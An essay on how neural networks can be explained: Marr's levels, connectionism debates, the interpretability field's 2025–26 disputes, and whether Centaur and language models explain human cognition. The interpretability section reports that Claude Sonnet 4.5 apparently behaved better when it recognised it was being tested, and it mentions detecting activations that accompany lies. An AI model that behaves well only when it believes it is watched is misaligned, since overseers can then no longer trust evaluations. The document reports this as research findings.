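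Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, suggests that whether an algorithm explains behaviour depends on the question being asked. If we ask why the network answered 2 rather than 102, it may be enough to say that the carry did not reach the decision about the leading 1. If we ask for everything that made a difference to this answer, we also need the units and their weights. A general explanation of why different systems make this kind of mistake should leave out those details, which vary between systems. Rumana thinks the mechanists' argument works for complete explanations of single events but fails for general ones. This seems better than siding entirely with or against the mechanists, because researchers ask both kinds of question about networks.

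### Rules as approximations

Psychologists had a related argument in the 1980s about what neural networks contribute to theories of the mind. James McClelland and David Rumelhart had proposed a network model of memory in which each experience slightly changes many connections, and each connection helps to store many experiences. John Morton's rival theory had a separate detector, called a logogen, for each word. In *A question of levels* (1985), Donald Broadbent accepted that memory is probably distributed in the way the network model proposed. But he argued that this is a fact about the implementation level, while psychological theories belong to the computational level. If he was right, the network model and Morton's theory did not compete, because they described different levels.

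Broadbent had pointed out that a distributed system can't compute anything that a system with separate stores couldn't. Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, replied that he had left out Marr's algorithmic level, where most psychological theories belong. They argued that psychologists need more than weak equivalence, which only requires two systems to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. For example, two methods of sorting a list give the same result, but one may need about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 items and the other only about 10,000.

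Some colleagues made a subtler objection, comparing Morton's theory to a program in a convenient language such as Pascal, and the network to the machine instructions that a compiler produces from it. They argued that both describe the same algorithm, so psychologists might as well use the readable version. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that the two match exactly only if someone wrote the Pascal program first. If someone wrote the machine instructions directly, there may be no Pascal program that matches them. This reply applies even more clearly to today's networks, because gradient descent sets their weights directly, without translating a readable program.

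They preferred a comparison with physics. Newton's laws approximate quantum theory well for everyday objects but fail for atoms, and physicists know when and why. Similarly, a logogen may be a useful approximation to a pattern in a network. Morton's theory has to specify whether a word has one logogen or three, but the network can contain something that behaves like half a logogen.

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) developed this into a general theory. He compared a network's connections to soft constraints. Each pushes the result one way or another, but the rest can outweigh it. Under ideal conditions, the constraints together can produce exactly the behaviour that a strict rule would. But the system never contained the rule, and under other conditions its behaviour departs from it.

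His main example is a small network that answers questions about an electrical circuit, such as how the voltages change if a resistance increases. One set of units represents changes in current, voltage and resistance. Another represents combinations of changes that the laws of physics allow. The two sets adjust each other hundreds of times until they settle on an answer. If the question is clear and the network has unlimited time, its answer always obeys Ohm's law (voltage equals current times resistance). If the question contradicts itself, the network satisfies as many constraints as it can, even if the result violates the law. By contrast, a program that reasoned by strict logic could deduce anything from a contradiction.

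In the adding network, the formula for t plays the role of the soft constraints. The same calculation produces the right answers and the 450 mistakes, including the one for 57 + 45, so the mistakes need no separate explanation.

The formula also explains effects that no all-or-nothing rule can. Suppose we double the carry signal that reaches the final unit. For 57 + 45, t becomes 9 + 0.6 − 9.5 = 0.1, and the answer changes from 2 to 102. Under the no-carry rule, the carry has no effect on this decision, so doubling it should change nothing. The rule gets this intervention wrong even though it predicts every answer the network gives. Ordinary interchange interventions would not reveal the problem, because they only replace a carry of 0 with 1 or the reverse, and neither change moves t across zero.

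The formula also predicts which correct answers would be most likely to change if the activations became slightly noisy. The model would be more likely to get 52 + 50 wrong than 20 + 30, because t is much closer to zero for 52 + 50.

In a commentary published with Smolensky's paper, Louise Antony and Joseph Levine asked what it could mean for a rule to be approximately true of a neural network. If nothing in the network corresponds to the rule's steps, the rule gives the right answers but a false account of how the network reaches them. If something does correspond to the steps, the network is one way of implementing the rule, and Smolensky has no rival theory.

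The adding network seems to fall between these two cases. It represents the tens digits and the carry, and combines them to determine whether to write the 1. The rule is approximate only in being all-or-nothing. But the objection is a serious problem for anyone who claims that a rule approximates a large network without saying which of the rule's steps the network carries out. Smolensky accepts part of this burden, saying that a theory of networks should establish when the rules are good approximations and explain why.

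### A microprocessor as a test case

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked whether neuroscientists' methods would lead to an explanation even with perfect data. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied these methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. Engineers designed the chip and know how it works, so Jonas and Kording could compare their results with the correct explanation.

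Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors, so they could record every transistor at every moment. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and analysed the chip as if it were a brain. They switched off one transistor at a time, looked for transistors whose activity followed what was on the screen, measured how groups of transistors varied together, and reduced the recordings to a few underlying patterns.

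The methods found plenty of structure, but much of it was misleading. Some transistors, when switched off, stopped only Donkey Kong, but it would be a mistake to call them "Donkey Kong transistors". A transistor performs a simple operation that any program can use, and only that game happened to need it. The activity of other transistors followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they did not directly set it. Some of the underlying patterns matched real signals, such as the chip's clock, but the analyses did not reveal how the chip is organised into parts that store numbers, add them and carry out instructions.

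A mechanist can point out that switching off the transistors did identify real causes, but the researchers did not know what larger parts those transistors belonged to. A functional analyst can add that even a perfect description of the chip would not explain why a barrel rolls down a ramp in Donkey Kong, because that depends on the game's program.

The study does not show that complete data are useless, because Jonas and Kording mostly ran standard analyses instead of testing specific ideas about the chip. Someone who suspected that the chip had an adding circuit could have chosen instructions that use addition and looked for matching changes. Nanda and colleagues came closer to this approach when they recognised waves in their clock-arithmetic network and then tested whether it used a specific algorithm. The chip is also unusual because its designers gave it well-separated parts.

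In a 2024 paper on AI interpretability and cognitive neuroscience, Martina Vilas, Federico Adolfi and colleagues argued that interpretability researchers face problems that neuroscientists have struggled with for decades. They recommended explanations that connect a network's behaviour, its algorithm and its implementation. Findings at one level can then rule out ideas at another. For the adding network, the pattern of mistakes suggests the no-carry rule, a search of the units rules out the account in which a later part deletes the 1, and the weight of 0.3 shows where the rule is only approximate.

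However, it is not always clear which level a claim about a language model belongs to. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls Marr's scheme a "leaky abstraction" because researchers often have to argue for where they draw the lines. The formula for t could count as an algorithm or as an implementation detail, and Broadbent raised much the same question.

### The dispute over the aims of interpretability

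Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define mechanistic interpretability as studying a neural network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that an explanation should match the network's internal steps as well as its outputs. They acknowledge that mechanistic interpretability depends on explanatory optimism, their name for the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise.

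In 2025, researchers disagreed openly about whether to keep pursuing this aim. In March, a group at Google DeepMind announced that it was giving less priority to sparse autoencoders. In its tests, simple probes detected harmful requests better than the autoencoders' features did. In April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for more work on mechanistic interpretability. He hoped the field would provide something like an MRI scan for AI within 5 to 10 years.

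Hendrycks and Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025) that years of effort had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the field rests on a flawed assumption. They regard large models as complex systems, like brains or the weather, whose behaviour can't be reduced to a few simple mechanisms. They recommend starting instead with patterns spread across a whole model, such as the activations that accompany a lie, and learning to detect and change them.

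But meteorologists also know why their methods work. Physicists can explain temperature and pressure by the motion of molecules, so they can predict when the usual gas laws will fail. At first, we have no such explanation for a pattern found by looking at a whole model. Even if the pattern usually accompanies lies, we don't know whether it will accompany an unfamiliar kind of lie. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that we don't need to describe every unit, but that doesn't mean we can do without an account of how the pattern arises.

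*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) described an awkward moment for the field in August 2025, when success stories were increasing fast but researchers were used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal. Potts co-authored the study of price comparisons in Alpaca.

Some of the doubts came from inside the field. Neel Nanda had led the study of the clock-arithmetic network, which is still one of the most complete explanations of a trained network. In December 2025, he and his team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which they gave up the goal of nearly complete reverse engineering for large models. They proposed instead to start from a practical safety problem, choose a task that shows whether a method helps, and try the simplest methods first.

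Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, researchers at Anthropic found directions in its activations that were related to recognising a test. When they suppressed some of these directions, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggested that its good behaviour in tests depended partly on noticing that they were tests. This evidence was useful even though the researchers did not know which steps the model takes to recognise a test.

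In the same month, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the more ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that understanding a network is valuable because it lets us tell apart explanations that fit the same behaviour, and that researchers can measure progress by whether their circuits become simpler and more faithful. He and his colleagues had trained small language models with nearly all their weights fixed at zero, which let them trace complete circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. However, these models take far more computing power to train than ordinary models of the same ability, so researchers cannot yet use the method to explain the models people use.

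The disagreement continued in January 2026, when Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* again presented looking inside models as one of the main defences against dangerous AI. Later results supported both sides. Llama 3.1 uses the same 28 units to add numbers, days and months, which suggests that large models contain compact algorithms that people can understand. But Sutter and colleagues used parasite features to show that a proposed algorithm can pass intervention tests on a trained language model even when the model does not use the algorithm's variables.

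The pragmatic approach seems better for problems that a company has to solve before its next release. But that doesn't show that the ambitious goal is impossible, and some safety questions seem to require achieving it. Testing a model's behaviour and suppressing a few directions can reveal a problem, but can't rule out that some other process in the model would cause harm in an untested situation.

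### Parts, errors and control

Whether an explanation needs real parts depends largely on which changes we want to understand. An engineer can delete the weight of 0.3 to make the adding network smaller without changing any of its answers, but if further training raises the weight to 0.6, all 450 mistakes will disappear. We can't predict the effect of the training from the no-carry rule, because nothing in the rule corresponds to the weight. But someone who only wants to know which sums to check by hand doesn't need to know about the weight. Povich, who defends the mechanists, says that he and Weiskopf agree that an explanation should show what would happen under different conditions and help us control the system. They disagree about which models can do this, and researchers can test that on a network by experiment.

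How much error is acceptable in an explanation depends partly on where the errors are. "It adds correctly" is right 95.5% of the time, but all 450 mistakes are among the 855 sums whose correct total is between 100 and 108. In this range, the description is wrong more than half the time. Anyone who uses the network to check whether a total has just passed 100 needs a better description. The problem is worse for a safety researcher, who may care most about inputs that almost never occur.

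A simple description can also seem to explain more than it does. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson (2021) distinguishes explaining a phenomenon from feeling that one understands it, and quotes Craver's warning that the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding.

Explaining a system is also different from being able to predict and control it. Astronomers can explain why the gas around a black hole flows like a thick liquid, but they can't do anything to it. An engineer, on the other hand, could repair the adding network by trial and error without knowing anything about carries. Adding 0.4 to t every time makes all 10,000 answers correct, while adding 0.6 makes the network answer 199 to 54 + 45. With more trials, the engineer could find that any increase between 0.2 and 0.5 works,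 and could then predict and control the network perfectly on these sums. The formula explains these limits, because t is 0.2 below the threshold for sums that need the missing 1, and 0.5 below it for sums such as 54 + 45, which must not get one.

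## Whether networks that predict human behaviour explain it

Some researchers propose trained networks as cognitive models of people. Ji-An and colleagues fitted networks to choices, using so few units that a graph can show what some of the networks do. The best-known recent proposal, Centaur, is a language model with 70 billion weights.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur as a step towards a single theory of the mind. Centaur is the language model Llama 3.1 trained further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments rewritten as text, with 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. Each transcript gives the instructions and then lists what the participant did, for example that they pressed C and got −8 points, then pressed B and got 0. Training kept the original weights fixed and adjusted about 100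 million added ones. Only the participants' responses counted towards the error, so Centaur learned to predict what people do next.

Binz and colleagues first tested Centaur on people whose data was left out of training, and then on experiments unlike those in the training data. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood per response (lower is better). A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the person's choice a probability of 64%, while 0.56 means 57%.

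| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Classical cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The two-stage task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A bandit task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Centaur predicted new people's behaviour better than the classical models did in all but one experiment. Its margin in the three-option task is less impressive than it looks, because the classical model, carried over from other tasks, scored barely better than the 1.10 expected from guessing.

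Testing the models on new people also gives Centaur an advantage. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists usually fit a classical model to each person separately, but here the models had to predict people they had never been fitted to. Centaur can still pick up a person's habits from the transcript.

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur's activations to predict brain scans of 94 people doing the two-stage task, and these predictions were better than those from Llama's activations, although Centaur's training included no brain data. But Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models a description of the task without training them on it, and some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur. Models without Centaur's special training could also match the brain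 scans well. A network's activations may resemble brain activity simply because the network and the person are doing the same task.

### Predicting a choice and playing the game

When Centaur predicts a choice, its input includes everything the person did up to that point. Playing the task alone, with only its own choices in the transcript, is harder. Wilson and Collins' choice-habit model predicted well but failed this test.

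Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on a reversal task, in which one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but it switched machines less clearly when it played alone. In some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end. The choices in this test came from a simulated Rescorla-Wagner learner, so the test shows that Centaur differs from that learner, not directly that it differs from people.

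The other two tasks used human data. In one, participants make four instructed choices between two machines and then have either one or six free choices. People explore more when they have six, because they can still use what they learn. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in this task (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored about as much. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce the effect of having more choices left. Both results can be right, because a model can explore as much as people do on average without exploring more when it has more choices left. The task was designed to measure that difference, so a model of exploration should show it.

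The last task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Psych-101. Participants have to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur continued to use old rules and failed to keep to correct ones far more often than people did. A model built for the task predicted people better than Centaur and behaved more like them.

### Removing the instructions

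Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, asked whether Centaur uses the instructions at all. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and changed the text in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions and kept the record of what happened on each trial.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output J.
- They deleted everything except the keys the participant had pressed.

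Centaur still predicted people better than the classical models on all four tasks with the first two changes, and on two of the tasks with only the keys. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the tasks.

This conclusion seems too strong, because a person's earlier choices are a legitimate basis for predicting the next one. If someone presses the same key on 80% of trials, predicting from that habit alone can give a score of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing between two keys. The instruction to output J is also a strange test for a system trained to predict people. The transcript that follows it shows a participant who often pressed something else, so a good predictor should infer that this participant is ignoring the instruction. Centaur did significantly better with the original text in every comparison, so it does use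 the context.

The experiment shows that a network can beat the classical models without a description of the task. A good score is therefore weak evidence that Centaur makes decisions the way people do. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, thinks the study does not refute the wider programme but shifts the burden of proof.

Other critics object that Centaur lacks people's limitations. Science (2025) reported complaints that it could recall far more digits than people can and react faster than any human. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but Centaur can take in a transcript of about 32,000 tokens at once, and nothing in its design makes it forget the eighth digit. Psych-101 includes digit-span experiments, but learning to predict people's mistakes on ordinary lists is different from having a limited memory.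 *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that even if the network behaved like a person in such tests, it is unclear what psychologists would have learned about the mind.

The researchers who built Centaur did not answer Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's study before its article appeared. They had partly anticipated the complaint about theory in their original paper, where they called turning Centaur into a unified theory the next step. Jagadish and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Centaur, have since written that researchers must keep checking any such simulator against human data it was not trained on. They are also adding more kinds of experiment, and information about individual participants, to the training data.

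### A cat with an elephant's skin

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues had made a similar case about vision in 2022, in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*. Networks trained to label photographs were then the best available predictors of how people classify images and how the visual parts of the brain respond to them. Bowers and colleagues objected that most tests of these networks only measure how well a network predicts responses to a set of images, without varying one property of the images at a time to find out which properties matter.

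In ordinary photographs, cats have both a cat's shape and a cat's fur. A network that identifies cats by fur and a person who identifies them by shape will therefore agree on nearly every picture. The network may also predict the person's brain activity well, because the pictures that differ in shape also differ in texture.

In an experiment published in 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, chose the shape only 22% of the time and otherwise chose the texture.

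Some researchers who build such networks replied that Bowers and colleagues had no better model to offer, and that studying one phenomenon after another would fragment the field. They preferred to add more comparisons with people to public benchmarks. The lack of a better model doesn't make the best predictor's process any more like a person's, though it is fair to ask critics for an alternative. Adding experiments like Geirhos's to the benchmarks would answer more of the objection.

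Another reply was that better training could remove the differences. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (Bowers and Malhotra, 2023), the critics accepted that more realistic data and different training goals might help, and noted wide agreement that psychological research should guide the work. In the same year, a Google network with 22 billion weights classified images by shape about 87% of the time. The 22% figure therefore applied to certain networks, not to neural networks in general. But a network that classifies by shape may still represent shape differently from people, and researchers need further experiments to find out.

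### Sharks, dolphins and language models

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* followed its debate about vision with one about language in 2026. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) regard language models as working systems that can show linguists how language might be learned and represented, but they don't think the models replace theories of grammar.

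Researchers can test a model's grammar more fairly by comparing the probabilities of sentences that differ in only one word, because a sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are. The early model GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired", which has rarer words. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. GPT-2 gave the right verb the higher probability in all but a few cases, while people produce the right verb in about 85% of such sentences.

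Futrell and Mahowald expect systems that solve the same hard problem to arrive at similar structures. In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) rejects this expectation and argues that language models are poor models of human language processing at all three of Marr's levels.

At the implementation level, he says, today's networks came from a decision to stop taking inspiration from biology, and their developers largely ignore what neuroscientists have found since. At the algorithmic level, he gives examples of different solutions to the same problem. Sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, and dolphins by using echoes. Programs can compute the Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it, by keeping the last two or by recomputing both from scratch each time. Both methods give 55 for the tenth number, but the first takes 8 additions and the second takes 54. At the computational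 level, he doubts that evolution produced anything as uniform as one elegant principle, and a theory based on such a principle would still have to be connected to processes the brain could carry out.

Resnik also imagines two aliens who read nearly everything ever written, become excellent conversationalists and let scientists probe their brains. He sees no reason to expect their brains to use the same mechanisms as people's. He is happy to use language models as tools, for example to estimate how predictable a word is to a reader, since this does not require assuming that the models work like the reader.

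In their response, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) accept that convergence is not guaranteed. But they think dolphin scientists would learn a lot from a shark they could examine freely, such as which parts of their theory apply to any hunter and which only to dolphins. This is a good reason to compare the two systems, but without guaranteed convergence, researchers can't assume that what they find in the shark is true of the dolphin.

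In a commentary published with Futrell and Mahowald's article, the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that they claim too little. He thinks language models carry out specific algorithms for linguistic tasks, and that researchers can use causal abstraction to test which algorithm a model uses, for example, to make verbs agree with their subjects. If a model used an algorithm from linguistic theory, this would suggest that the algorithm is a robust solution to the problem. If it used a different one, linguists might re-examine how people do the task.

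Futrell and Mahowald support this work but doubt that it will give such clear answers. Flexible methods can find structure that isn't there, and real networks may only approximate any algorithm a linguist would write down. Futrell and Mahowald point out that the brain is unlikely to contain tidy algorithms either. That seems right, but it makes networks harder to compare with brains. If both only roughly follow the same algorithm, researchers also have to check whether the two depart from it in the same places. Otherwise there is little evidence for anything close to strong equivalence.

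### Symbols for the problem, networks for the process

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* proposes a way to keep both kinds of theory. Many psychologists have argued that people think with symbols, which are separate elements combined by rules. Their evidence was that people combine familiar ideas in new ways, say things nobody has said before and learn from a few examples. The paper argues that neural networks now do these things so well that the abilities are no longer evidence of which process produces them. For example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure not found in its training data.

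But the networks learned these abilities from language, computer code and mathematics, which have symbolic structure. The paper therefore suggests that symbolic theories describe the problem to be solved (Marr's computational level), while networks come closer to describing the process that approximately solves it.

For example, addition correctly describes the task the language model GPT-J faces when given 36 + 59, even if it reaches 95 by rotating its internal representations of the numbers. Rules of grammar could likewise describe correct English while people and language models both produce it some other way.

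The argument removes one reason for believing that people use symbolic procedures, but it doesn't show that they don't. Networks might also contain such procedures. Futrell and Mahowald say that finding the structures of formal grammar inside a language model would be a striking victory for the linguists who proposed them. Networks also learn from far more language than children, who hear or read an estimated 10 to 100 million words. Large models train on trillions, and models trained on only as many words as a child gets have been much less capable. So a network could be a fair account of how adults use language but a poor account of how children learn it.

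*Whither symbols* also says that even the most successful networks will have no theoretical value unless researchers can interpret them.

### More than a second black box

If nobody knows how a network produces its predictions, offering it as a model of the mind replaces one unexplained system with another, however accurate the predictions are. Da Pelo and colleagues recall a remark by Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener that the best model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one. A perfect copy of a person would predict everything the person does, but psychologists would still have the same questions they started with.

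Futrell and Mahowald answer that the exchange is still worthwhile, because researchers know how the network is built and can intervene on it. For open models such as Pythia and OLMo, they also know what it was trained on. Although this access is not itself an explanation, researchers can use it to find the network's algorithm and test whether people use it too, or to do experiments that would be impossible or unethical with people.

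Researchers can train two networks on exactly the same sentences but with different ways of learning, which they can't do with children. For example, turning "The dog that can swim has barked" into a question requires moving "has", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, to the front. A learner who had seen only simpler sentences might instead move the first auxiliary verb and produce "Can the dog that swim has barked?" Futrell and Mahowald describe networks that learned this kind of shortcut, and others that learned the correct structure from the same data because they had a different training goal.

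Another commentary in the 2026 exchange discusses why children become worse at learning grammar around puberty. One theory is that knowing a first language interferes. In language models, however, learning a first language made the second faster to learn. The decline appeared only when researchers restricted how much the weights could change partway through training, which resembles brain maturation more than an effect of experience. This counts against the idea that experience with one language must produce the decline in any learner, but it doesn't prove that maturation causes the decline in children.

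Futrell and Mahowald estimate that training a small model for this kind of research uses about 36 cents' worth of electricity.

A network can also help psychologists find a better model without being the explanation itself. Binz and colleagues used Centaur this way on an experiment in which people chose between two products rated by four experts, who were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The language model DeepSeek-R1 read the data and suggested that people choose the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the best expert. As a formal model, this strategy scored 181.7 on the AIC, a measure similar to the BIC (lower is better). That was better than the three strategies in the original study but worse than Centaur's 72.5.

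Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the new model did not. This is one of them:

| | Expert right 90% of the time | 80% | 70% | 60% | Positive ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A (chosen) | Positive | Negative | Negative | Positive | 2 |
| Product B | Negative | Positive | Positive | Positive | 3 |

In all of these choices, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the tie-breaking rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the score improved to 71.7.

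If Centaur's advantage came from habits such as pressing the same key again, the method could lead psychologists to add a feature to their model that has nothing to do with how people weigh evidence. In this case, the pattern was a plausible way of choosing, and a new experiment could test it. The resulting model predicts these choices about as well as Centaur, and a person can work through it by hand.
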